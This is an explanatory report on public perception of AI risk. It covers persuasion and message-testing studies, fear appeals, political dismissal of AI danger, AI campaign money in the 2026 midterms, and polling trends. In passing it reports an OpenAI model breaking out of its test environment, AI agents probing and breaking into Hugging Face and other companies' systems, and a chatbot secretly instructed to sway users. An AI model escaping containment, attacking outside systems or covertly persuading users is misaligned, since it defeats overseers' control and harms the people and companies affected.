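
Betty Li Hou and colleagues had people read longer texts than headlines in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, the study of human-like wording mentioned earlier. They added a "Doomsday" condition to check that one sitting could change anyone's views. In it, 97 Americans read excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and other severe harms, one of which said that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons.

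The researchers assessed the results with Bayes factors, which measure how many times better the data fit a real change than no change. A factor near 1 is inconclusive, and a large one means strong evidence but not necessarily a large change. After the reading, participants took a more negative view of AI's effect on society (a Bayes factor of about 147,000) and had less confidence that testing could make AI safe (about 37). Their views on whether the user or the developer is responsible for AI's harms hardly changed, nor did their expectations about AI replacing human workers. The result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI. That is surprising, since loss of control is close to what such articles warn about, but a test with 97 people may miss a modest change.

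This part of the study had no control group. Hou and colleagues compared the readers only with their own earlier answers, so some may have changed their replies because they guessed what the researchers expected. To avoid repetition, the researchers also asked different questions about safety testing and loss of control before and after the reading, and everyone received them in the same order. If the later questions on testing prompted more doubt, confidence would have appeared to fall regardless of what people had read. The question about society was identical both times, so that result is the most trustworthy.

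In the main experiment on wording, some participants read that nobody understands how language models "think", and others read that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. For nearly every outcome, the human-like wording had no detectable effect across the 718 participants. Critics who fear that such wording gives the public an exaggerated idea of AI may still be right about the effect of years of exposure, which a single session cannot reproduce.

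*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a 20-point jump in the Harvard audience's median estimate of the risk, but the mean rose by only six points, and 61 percent of the audience did not change their answer. People chose from seven broad bands, so the median could only move in large steps. Nate Soares, who gave the talk, also co-wrote the survey report. The experts who grew less worried were two out of ten.

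Experts' views seem hard to change in other settings too. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, AI experts became slightly more concerned on average after reading passages about AI safety, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

### Which messages people pick

The largest published comparison of campaign messages about AI comes from Trippenbach and colleagues, who showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages in October 2025. The messages covered six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Messages about jobs worked best, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle, and existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, but it ranked fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds.

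The researchers used best-worst scaling. Each question showed four of the messages, chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. Each person answered 15 questions and so saw 60 messages, counting repeats, which were common. The whole sample saw 63,780 displays, or about 3,500 for each message.

A simple score for a message is the number of times people picked it as best, minus the number of times they picked it as worst, divided by the number of times they saw it. For example, if people see a message about jobs 3,543 times and pick it as best 1,400 times and as worst 500 times, its score is 900 divided by 3,543, or about +0.25. A message with those counts reversed scores about −0.25. Unlike ordinary ratings, this method prevents people from calling every message compelling.

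Because every question produces one winner and one loser, the ranking shows only how the messages compare with each other, and some must score below zero even if all 18 are persuasive. If 10 percent of people would sign a petition without seeing any message, 30 percent after one about jobs and 20 percent after one about extinction, the extinction message would double the number of signatures and still rank below the jobs message. The test had no comparison group that saw no message, so it can't show whether any of the messages work at all. It also recorded which messages people found compelling, but not whether anyone signed a petition or contacted a politician.

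Each theme had only three messages, so one badly written message could pull down the theme's average, as a line about an AI therapist did for mental health. The themes also cut across the usual division between present and catastrophic harms. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, a catastrophe people can picture, did better than messages about extinction. Existential risk may therefore do poorly partly because it sounds abstract. Dial tests by the polling firm Engagious fit this explanation, since audiences began to find catastrophic risk believable once they heard about the Hugging Face break-in.

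Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to mobilise the public on AI risk, and they believe the existential danger is real. They had no wish to see it rank last, which makes the result more credible. But they do have an interest in defending their strategy, which is built on everyday concerns, and their own focus groups point to a difficulty with it. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

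### Telling people that AI is not conscious

Other communicators want to discourage people from thinking about an AI takeover. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises campaigners to define AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, and to add that it is not aware or conscious as humans are. In focus groups and interviews, participants who had said that AI thinks for itself and might take over seemed reassured and began to speak of it as something people control.

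The evidence behind the advice varies in quality. Between July 2022 and March 2023, the FrameWorks Institute surveyed 7,867 American adults in three experiments, each with a control group that read no message. Most of the messages concerned bias. Explanations of how people build and run AI lowered agreement that AI does not need humans by 4 to 6 percent compared with the control group. A message that AI "echoes" the interests of the powerful raised agreement that biased AI causes harm by 6.5 percent, while an echo message that left out power had no reliable effect. These effects are small but believable. The finding about takeover fears has much weaker support, since it comes from the interviews and six online discussions with six people each.

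The reassurance is also mistaken, because an AI does not need to be conscious to escape human control. Researchers who worry about losing control of AI do not assume that it will be conscious, and the OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment did not need feelings to do so. A campaigner who follows this advice may correct the false belief that AI has a mind like ours but leave people thinking that a machine without one cannot escape control. The FrameWorks Institute did not test for this because it treats the existential threat as a misconception.

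When moderators in the study's discussions introduced examples of AI harming people through policing, health insurance or child welfare, the conversation shifted from the existential threat to preventing those harms. This is the reverse of the distraction hypothesis, in which talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. People can rate several risks as serious on a scale, but discussing one leaves less time for the others. Only 36 people took part, with a moderator guiding them, so this is only a hint that attention can shift in either direction.

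### Fear, avoidance and action

Trippenbach and colleagues offer a psychological explanation for why messages about existential risk perform poorly. According to terror management theory, people who are reminded of their own death defend themselves by dismissing the reminder and clinging to their existing beliefs. A slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" would then catch people's attention, but they would dismiss it. Trippenbach and colleagues add that people underestimate exponential growth and pay less attention to dangers with no link to their own lives. They note that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low throughout the warnings. Searches for "AI regulation" rose only in August 2025, after news reports about Adam Raine, a teenager who had killed himself after conversations with a chatbot.

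The part about death is the weakest. None of the research cited for it tested messages about AI, and a 2022 study by Richard Klein and colleagues, run across many laboratories, failed to reproduce the result of one of the theory's classic experiments. Low search traffic does not show avoidance either, since people who feel they have understood a warning have no reason to look it up. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments rated the danger higher after reading headlines about human extinction instead of dismissing them. But they were paid to read, and in ordinary life a person who dislikes a headline can scroll past it.

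Research on health warnings better explains when fear helps. The communication scholar Kim Witte proposed in 1992 that frightened people act to reduce a danger if they believe they can do something that works. Otherwise, they try to reduce their fear by denying the danger or not thinking about it. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 papers in 2015 and found that frightening messages had a modest average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour, and worked better when they also told people what to do. They found no conditions in which such messages reliably backfired.

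If this carries over to AI, the problem with extinction warnings is mainly that, unlike Angelina Jolie's article, they seldom give people anything to do, and less that they frighten people. Most of the British adults whom Cave and colleagues surveyed felt unable to influence AI at all, and according to Witte, this feeling leads people to avoid a threat. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by giving randomly assigned groups the same warning about AI, with and without a realistic step to take.

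Support for policy may not require fear. In the first round of tests in Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), participants backed six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Agreeing with a policy in a focus group takes little effort, so this is weak evidence of what people would do to support one.

### How long the effects last

All the experiments on AI risk described here measured opinion within minutes of the message. Studies of persuasion on other subjects that followed up weeks or months later suggest that most of the effect fades. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed a political issue with a chatbot that was trying to change their minds. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the change remained. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), skilled human persuaders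 moved opinions by 7.3 points on the day, but five to ten months later the effect was 0.4 points, too small to detect. The AI's effect shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 over the same period.

These people had one conversation each, whereas the public hears about AI every day. A pilot in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) comes a little closer to everyday exposure. Researchers randomly divided 4,423 people between two versions of a chatbot. One had hidden instructions to defend social media whenever the subject came up, and the other was told to give a balanced account. While the instructions were active, the first version moved its users' attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations compared with the second, a small shift relative to how much people differ. The difference was 0.10 three weeks after the instructions ended and 0.03 after nine weeks, too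 small to distinguish from zero.

The biased chatbot's most lasting effect was on users' beliefs about scientists' views. Users who had talked to it remained less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful, by about 0.1 standard deviations, almost until the end of the study. The MMR coverage had a similar effect in Britain, where the mistaken idea that the evidence was evenly balanced spread after most of the stories had stopped.

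## How AI risk is played down

Companies promote AI's benefits, some politicians deny its dangers, and many people use it every day without coming to harm. Any of these can lower the perceived risk, though not always with good reason.

### Hidden hazards

In a 1991 essay, Jeanne and Roger Kasperson asked why societies overlook some serious risks until the damage is severe. They argued that ignorance is only part of the answer, and that the nature of a hazard and of the society in which it occurs can also keep signs of danger weak, whether or not anyone conceals them deliberately. They described five kinds of hidden hazard. The essay predates modern AI, so the examples in the last column only illustrate how the categories might apply.

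| Kind of hazard | Why it gets little attention | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Global elusive | Its effects are slow, diffuse and spread over many countries | People gradually hand over decisions to machines |
| Ideological | Shared values minimise the harm or exaggerate the benefits | People accept harms as the price of progress or national strength |
| Marginal | It falls on people far from wealth and power | Kenyan workers read abusive text for under $2 an hour to help build a filter for OpenAI |
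| Amplification-driven | Ordinary risk assessments miss its secondary impacts | A few convincing deepfakes make people doubt genuine recordings |
| Value-threatening | Technology changes ways of life faster than institutions can adapt | Chatbots replace human company |

Extinction does not fit this scheme well, because it is one of the best-known risks of AI and, according to the Quinnipiac poll, most Americans are at least somewhat concerned about it. Attenuation here would mostly mean that people who have heard the warnings stop taking them seriously.

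### Everyday use

Slovic linked unfamiliarity to alarm, so regular use of AI should make it less frightening, just as years of driving make seat belts seem unnecessary to some people. The political scientist Michael Horowitz and colleagues examined this with American surveys from 2018 and 2020 about uses of AI in self-driving cars, surgery, weapons and cyber defence. People who knew more about AI were more supportive of every use except weapons, but people were less supportive when AI would take over something they were used to doing themselves.

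Researchers at the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG compared surveys in 17 countries from before and after the release of ChatGPT. They found that people had become less trusting of AI and more worried about it, although more of them were using it. Using AI could still have calmed people, since worry might have risen faster if fewer had tried it, but other influences outweighed any calming effect.

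The number of people using AI is also a poor measure of how safe the public feels. Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel found in 2025 that people who understood AI least were the most willing to use it, because it seemed magical to them. They were also more likely to think it was unethical and to fear its effects. A company therefore can't treat its millions of users as proof that the public feels safe.

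### Promises of benefit

Information about a technology's benefits can lower its perceived risk without mentioning risk. In experiments published in 2000, Melissa Finucane, Slovic and colleagues gave students information about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Students who learned that a technology had large benefits often judged its risks to be smaller, although this effect did not appear in every comparison. They seemed to base their judgements of both risk and benefit on a general good or bad feeling about the technology.

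The evidence is weaker for AI. In the experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, the optimistic sentence about AI did not reliably raise support by itself. Promised benefits may also increase support for a technology without making people feel safer, since about half of the Europeans who saw both benefits and a risk in GM food still wanted to encourage it.

In the United States, much of the promotion in 2026 concerned data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers* (Ecarma, 2026) reported that Build American AI, a nonprofit group, spent tens of millions of dollars on this promotion. In one post, the group said data centres "are not evil" and praised them for providing jobs. President Donald Trump warned that communities that rejected data centres would end up "backwards and poor", according to TechRadar's *'Backwards and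 poor': Trump slams local pushback against AI data centers*.

Neither approach seems to have won voters over. On November 3, 2026, they rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, as Stan (2026) noted in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Many were probably thinking about electricity bills or local land rather than AI safety, so the votes are weak evidence of how risky people think AI itself is.

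### The race with China

A politician can accept that AI is dangerous and still oppose slowing it down because they think a Chinese lead would be worse. Trump also put staying ahead of China first, but he rejected the fear of extinction, according to Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026). Days later he wrote that only China was happy about the opposition to AI and data centres. Sam Altman of OpenAI, by contrast, wrote that competitive pressure could not justify "recklessness" and asked the government to help with international coordination.

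The evidence that this argument reduces concern is circumstantial. Politicians use it often, which suggests that they expect it to work. But in a 2025 Gallup survey, 79 percent of Americans said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 80 percent wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if development slowed, so many people evidently wanted both. Support for the rules could well have been lower if the second question had mentioned that China might gain from the delay.

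### Dismissal and denial

Some critics dismiss warnings about AI as science fiction or as advertising by the companies that issue them. In September 2026, after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump first blamed "negative" forces, according to AFP's *Trump dismisses AI safety warnings as ‘negative’ forces* (2026). On September 14 he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", as ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reported, and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, agreed with him that there was too much alarmism. Nvidia sells the chips AI companies depend on, so Huang had a commercial reason to object to a slowdown.

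Trump also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Listeners often give extra weight to people who argue against their own interest, but Trump treated the executives' call for regulation as a reason to question their business sense.

His administration did not treat the risk entirely as a hoax. Six technology executives later signed his voluntary safety agreement, as Rozen (2026) reported in *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation*. They promised to work with independent auditors and to keep their AI from hacking into other systems.

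Experiments on other subjects suggest that a president's opinion can influence his supporters. In 2017, Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope asked Americans about several policies, telling some that Trump supported the liberal position and others that he supported the conservative one. Strong Republicans and people who knew little about politics tended to side with him whichever position he was said to hold. The study measured policy positions rather than beliefs about danger.

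In February 2020 the Fox News host Tucker Carlson warned his viewers about COVID-19 while his colleague Sean Hannity played it down. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that places where Hannity was relatively more popular had more cases and deaths in the early weeks of the pandemic. They accounted for other differences between places by using variation in when people tend to watch television. This is good evidence that a trusted commentator can lead people to underestimate a real risk, with serious consequences.

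Whether Trump did the same for AI is unknown. The Politico poll described by The Express Tribune ran from September 13 to 15, so some people answered before his "hoax" post and some after. Sixty percent of his 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, compared with 70 percent of Kamala Harris's voters. His denial had not persuaded most of his voters by then, but the poll does not show how many would have been worried without it. AI also differs from the virus, whose effects people could soon see in 2020 as hospitals filled up.

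### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

Companies and investors also spent heavily on the November 2026 congressional elections, mainly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they act independently of the candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan. White (2026) calculated in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the cryptocurrency industry spent about $170 million.

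Two rival networks dominated political spending on AI. The table shows how much each network says it has raised and how much it has spent on candidates, as tracked independently by Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* for the first network and by Transformer for the second.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | One national set of AI rules that overrides state laws, with light regulation | Stronger safeguards, and no federal override of state laws without them |
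| Main known donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and their firm; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Anthropic |
| Money raised, by its own count | Over $140 million by April 2026 | $80 million by June 2026 |
| Spending on candidates | At least $37.6 million | About $26.4 million |

The fundraising totals come from Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Both totals include money for nonprofit groups as well as super PACs. The spending figure for Public First is the sum of the totals in Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* and *Defending Our Values PAC*, which cover its Democratic and Republican arms.

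The industry was therefore funding both sides of the argument. Brockman helped fund Leading the Future while OpenAI's executives were calling for federal safety rules. OpenAI said the donation was personal, and Leading the Future says it wants a strong national framework rather than no rules. Critics of Public First suspect that Anthropic supports regulation that would benefit its own business (Citation Needed, *Public First*). Anthropic has also given millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to the network, on the condition that the money not be spent on elections (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026).

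The largest contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

Most of the money from AI super PACs could not have changed what voters thought about AI, because the advertisements often did not mention it. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future funded one advertisement that praised a Democrat in Utah for fighting Trump's movement and another that called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees also tailored their praise to each party's voters. This spending can weaken the response to AI risk by helping to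 elect lawmakers who oppose strict rules, without reducing public concern.

Build American AI, a nonprofit affiliated with Leading the Future, has run advertisements asking Congress for a single national standard for AI. Such groups can discuss candidates and issues without naming their donors, as NOTUS explains. Viewers who would discount a message from an AI company may therefore not know whether one paid for the advertisement.

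The results were mostly disappointing for the industry. Leading the Future's super PACs spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, and she lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Still, most Republicans in the closest races lost whichever side of the AI dispute had supported them, so their losses probably had more to do with the party's bad night than with AI. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending went to contested general election races. He interprets this as a retreat from an angry public, but supporting likely winners is also a cheap way to gain influence in Congress.

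Lobbying is harder to assess because disclosure forms list the subjects that lobbyists raised but not the arguments they made. The forms therefore don't show whether a lobbyist played down a danger or warned about it. OpenAI's reported spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000. These sums are far smaller than the campaign money.

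### When reassurance helps and when it delays protection

The best argument for playing down a risk is that alarm can also cause deaths. Stephen Jarvis and colleagues estimated that Germany's decision to close its reactors after Fukushima caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly from air pollution by the coal-fired power stations that replaced some of the lost electricity. Driverless cars may be a similar case within AI. Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that its cars had far fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. In a survey that year by the motoring organisation AAA, about six in ten American drivers said they were afraid to ride in a driverless car. If Waymo's figures hold up, reassuring those people would save lives.

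That argument depends on a long safety record, which does not exist for AI systems that nobody has built yet. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Millions of safe conversations with today's chatbots are little evidence about that risk. Price argued that even a low probability does not justify ignoring such a risk, because the possible harm is so large.

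Playing down a risk can keep a warning hidden until the same mistake causes an accident. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling too soon. The reactor was running at low power, and they closed off the leak in time. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, urged the company to warn its other customers about the mistake. The company had not done so when operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake in March 1979.

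AI may have had a near miss of this kind in 2026. OpenAI's agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before the July break-in, according to The Express Tribune. The parallel is only partial unless someone recognised the probing as a warning at the time.

Reassurance that proves wrong can also make people doubt later reassurance, as British ministers found with BSE. A government that has called AI risk a hoax may face the same disbelief if it has to tell people which systems are safe to use after a serious AI accident.

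## How public concern about AI has moved, and what moved it

By autumn 2026 Americans had heard company leaders call AI a threat to humanity and their president call that threat a hoax. Polls can show how opinion moved in response only if pollsters repeat the same question, but most surveys about AI record opinion at a single moment, according to Our World in Data, a website that compiles long-run statistics. The site relies on YouGov, one of the few polling firms to track American views over time.

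### Concern from 2023 to spring 2026

Since April 2023 YouGov has asked Americans how concerned they are about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race". The earliest figures below come from YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), a poll of 20,810 adults, and the latest from YouGov (2026). The 2024 figure comes from MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, which reports a survey with the same wording, probably also by YouGov.

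| Date of poll | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 3, 2023 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| April 7–11, 2023 | 18% | 28% | 46% |
| November 20, 2023 | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| November 27 – December 3, 2024 | – | – | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | – | 37% |
| June 27–30, 2025 | 16% | 27% | 43% |
| March 31 – April 2, 2026 | 18% | 27% | 45% |

Concern fell by about ten points between spring 2023 and the end of 2024, then climbed back almost to where it had started. The 2025 and 2026 polls had margins of error of about four points. Because either poll in a comparison can be off, the difference between them has to exceed about five and a half points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The fall and the overall recovery both exceed that threshold. The six-point rise between March and June 2025 barely does, and the small rise after June 2025 does not.

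Bentley University and Gallup also recorded a dip. The share of Americans who said AI does more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2024. The Pew Research Center, which asks whether people feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, found no such dip. The share who were more concerned rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023 and was still 50 percent in June 2025.

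### Did the warnings of 2023 and 2025 raise concern?

The one-sentence statement on extinction appeared at the end of May 2023. When YouGov repeated its question that November, concern was three points lower than in April, so the statement had no lasting effect detectable in the polls. It may have raised concern briefly, with a spike in June that faded before the November poll. Similarly, support for new reactors recovered half its loss within nine months of the Three Mile Island accident.

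YouGov also began polling Americans too late to record any earlier jump. Its first poll came less than two weeks after the open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and four months after ChatGPT's release. Pew's figures suggest that general concern rose substantially at about that time.

Since 2016, YouGov has asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. According to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023), 5 percent chose robots or AI in 2016, 7 percent in February 2022 and 17 percent shortly after the extinction statement. No other cause gained in those last fifteen months, which also included ChatGPT's release and the pause letter. The share who expected an extinction event in their lifetime hardly changed, so Britons had apparently moved AI up the list of possible catastrophes without becoming more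 afraid of catastrophe in general.

The warnings did not change people's first thoughts about AI, either. In the 2023 survey, 17 percent of Britons thought first of its apocalyptic potential, while 52 percent thought first of everyday matters such as jobs. When Britain hosted a summit on AI safety that November and the warnings returned to the front pages, the figures were 18 and 50 percent, according to YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*.

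Two widely discussed works about AI catastrophe appeared in 2025: *AI 2027*, an online scenario published in April with an ending in which AI kills nearly everyone, and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September. Concern about extinction rose six points between March and June 2025, so *AI 2027* could have contributed. But YouGov (2025) found that other worries grew by a similar amount in the same months. The share of Americans who were very concerned about deepfakes rose from 58 to 63 percent, and the share very concerned about losing face-to-face contact rose from 41 to 46 percent. A story about extinction is unlikely to have caused either of these increases.

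The timing also suggests a broader change of mood. The share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34 percent in December 2024 to 40 percent in March 2025, before the scenario came out, and to 47 percent in June. By April 2026 it was 46 percent, and worries about deepfakes and face-to-face contact had also levelled off. Concern about extinction was only two points higher than before the book, too small a difference to mean anything.

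### How the wording changes the number

Polls in autumn 2026 produced much higher figures. In mid-September, the Politico poll asked Americans how great a risk there was that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune reports that 17 percent called it "almost certain", 20 percent significant and 26 percent moderate. News reports rounded the 63 percent total up to two thirds. Another 22 percent saw a very small risk or none, according to Landymore (2026) in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University reported that 38 percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

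The gap between the 73 percent from Quinnipiac and the 45 percent that YouGov found in April does not by itself show that concern soared, because polls that asked Americans about the same danger in different words were already getting very different answers before September. In a poll by The Argument, a political magazine, about a quarter of voters thought extinction from AI was likely. YouGov (2025) gave Americans the list of extinction causes it had used in Britain, and only 16 percent included AI among their three choices. In early 2026 YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI.

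| Pollster and date | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, August 2025 | AI is among the three likeliest causes of extinction | 16% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Extinction from AI is likely | about 25% |
| YouGov, February–March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
| YouGov, March–April 2026 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 45% |
| Politico, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
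| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

Part of the difference comes from the words "will" and "could". A person can be sure that AI could destroy humanity and still think it probably will not, so Politico's 17 percent is hard to interpret too. A threat to survival is also a milder outcome than the end of the human race, since people can survive a threat. YouGov used similar wording in Britain and got a similar result, with 75 percent of adults concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity.

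Roughly a third of the gap between the YouGov and Quinnipiac polls also comes from how many people gave no opinion. In YouGov's April 2026 poll, 18 percent were not sure, while at most 2 percent gave Quinnipiac no answer. If YouGov had left out the unsure, its 45 percent would have been about 54.

People also readily say they are concerned when a pollster suggests a specific disaster. In April 2023 YouGov first asked Americans about the end of humanity from any cause, and 43 percent said they were concerned. It then named nine possible causes. Two thirds were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, 46 percent about AI and 25 percent about an alien invasion, and one in ten were concerned about all nine. Logically, nobody should be more concerned about one cause of extinction than about extinction from any cause.

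Preceding questions seem to matter less. YouGov's first poll mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity" just before asking about extinction, and critics suspected this had frightened respondents. In its second poll, YouGov moved the question about a pause, which had contained the phrase, to after the one about extinction, and let people answer that extinction by AI was impossible. The result was again 46 percent.

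### Liberals and conservatives move apart

The clearest evidence of change in 2026 is the split between liberals and conservatives, because YouGov asked both groups the same question three years apart. According to *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By September 2026, the figures were 61 and 44 percent. Liberals make up roughly a quarter of American adults, so their rise alone would lift the national figure by about five points.

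Other polls suggest roughly when the gap opened. In October 2025 Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decisions, found that political alignment had no significant effect on Americans' overall concern about AI. Polls from early 2026 show a gap, and some from September show a wider one, including the one in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*.

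| Question and date | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, 2023 | Liberals 42% | Conservatives 45% |
| AI among three likeliest causes of extinction, August 2025 | Democrats 12% | Republicans 18% |
| Concerned that a technology will end the human race, February–March 2026 | Democrats 46% | Republicans 37% |
| AI's effect on society will be negative, March–April 2026 | Democrats 51% | Republicans 41% |
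| Concerned about AI ending humanity, September 2026 | Liberals 61% | Conservatives 44% |
| At least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, September 2026 | Harris voters 70% | Trump voters 60% |
| Risks of AI are very serious, September 2026 | Democrats 53% | Republicans 29% |

The 2025 figures probably understate Democrats' concern. People could choose only three causes, and 56 percent of Democrats chose climate change, compared with 12 percent of Republicans. The September polls differ on how far apart the two sides are. Far more Democrats than Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, but Harris and Trump voters were equally likely to tell Politico that the risk of extinction was "almost certain".

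Conservatives' concern did not fall, but Trump's dismissals may have kept it from rising. Alternatively, liberals may have become more suspicious of AI because Trump promoted it, while conservatives changed little for reasons unrelated to him. Both explanations fit the published figures.

### What came together by September 2026

Several developments may have raised public concern around the same time. The heads of the leading AI companies called for a slowdown, and news outlets reported that AI agents had attacked outside companies' systems. Many people feared for their jobs, and the danger from AI became a subject of partisan dispute.

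Job fears are the weakest explanation for a sudden rise, because they were already widespread and had changed little. In August 2025, 62 percent of Americans expected AI to destroy more jobs than it created. In March 2026, 70 percent told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that it would probably reduce the number of jobs. Worry about one's own job changed even less, from about 35 percent of American workers in July 2023 to 36 percent in April 2026, according to YouGov.

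Britain may be different. Lancaster University's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising* reports that 54 percent of British adults were worried about employment, up 13 points from a year earlier. AI was not the only reason for the worry, since employers were also cutting staff as the labour market slowed. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that seven in ten Britons were worried about AI's economic effects.

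Americans' answers to one repeated question hardly changed between March and September 2026, although the attacks and the leaders' calls to slow down came in between. In September, 53 percent told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 34 percent expected more good than harm. Perhaps concern about human survival did not rise much either, and Quinnipiac's 73 percent mostly reflects its wording. Or people may have come to fear a catastrophe without expecting their own daily lives to get worse. The same person can hold both views. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 63 percent of frequent AI users were concerned about extinction, compared with 37 percent of people who never used AI, but in 2025 regular users were more likely than not to think AI would be good for society.

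Ordinary polls cannot show how much of the remaining change came from the warnings, the attacks or party politics. All three reached the whole country within a few months, so there is no unexposed group for comparison. They also influenced one another. The attacks gave company leaders a reason to issue warnings, Trump denied those warnings, and most people learned of all of this from the same news reports. Even asking people why they were worried would not settle the question, because people are often poor judges of what changed their minds.

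### How researchers could separate the causes

Daily polling could isolate the effect of a single event. Pollsters would interview a fresh sample each day and compare answers from just before and just after the event. They would need about 1,600 people in the week before and 1,600 in the week after, or roughly 230 a day, to have a four in five chance of detecting a five-point change. The method works only if nothing else important happens in the same days, which was not true of mid-September 2026.

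Politico's poll came close to this design by accident, because Trump posted on the second of its three days that the danger was a hoax. Its pollsters could compare Trump voters who answered on the first day with those who answered on the last. But if the 2,064 interviews were spread evenly over the three days, each group would contain only about 220 people. A change would have to be about 13 points to have the same four in five chance of showing up. People who answer an online survey on its first day may also differ from those who answer later.

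In a panel survey, researchers interview the same people repeatedly, so they can see who changed. They could learn whether liberals became more worried or worried people began to call themselves liberals, which separate samples cannot show. They could also ask people beforehand which news they follow, then check whether those who heard about the attacks changed more than those who did not. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed members of a randomly recruited panel about AI in February and March 2026 and again in June and July, with about 1,300 people in each wave. Those waves provide a baseline from before the September warnings.

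Comparing countries could help separate the effect of party politics from other causes of concern. If concern rose more in the United States than in Britain after the same warnings, and opinion in the two countries would otherwise have moved in parallel, the difference would be due to something particular to America, such as the partisan dispute. That is a strong assumption, because the countries also differ in their job markets and newspapers. In September 2026, after a week of warnings, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in Britain too. American party politics is therefore unlikely to be the only cause, although worry about AI's impact includes much besides extinction.

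## Whether public beliefs about AI risk match expert assessments

Polls show that many Americans and Britons worry about AI, but not whether they worry too much or too little. Claiming that films or famous people have distorted public beliefs requires a baseline, and most people use expert opinion. Researchers have argued since 1988 about whether the social amplification framework depends on using expert opinion as that baseline.

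### Does the framework assume a true risk?

In 1988 Kasperson and colleagues wrote that the usual technical measure of risk was too narrow to be the main standard for policy. They described amplification as a possible correction. Analysts who counted only deaths at Three Mile Island missed most of the damage, so a strong public reaction could bring official assessments closer to the full harm. Yet Kasperson and colleagues described the public's indifference to radon as attenuation because the scientific evidence showed a serious hazard, so in that case they were comparing public perception with expert assessment.

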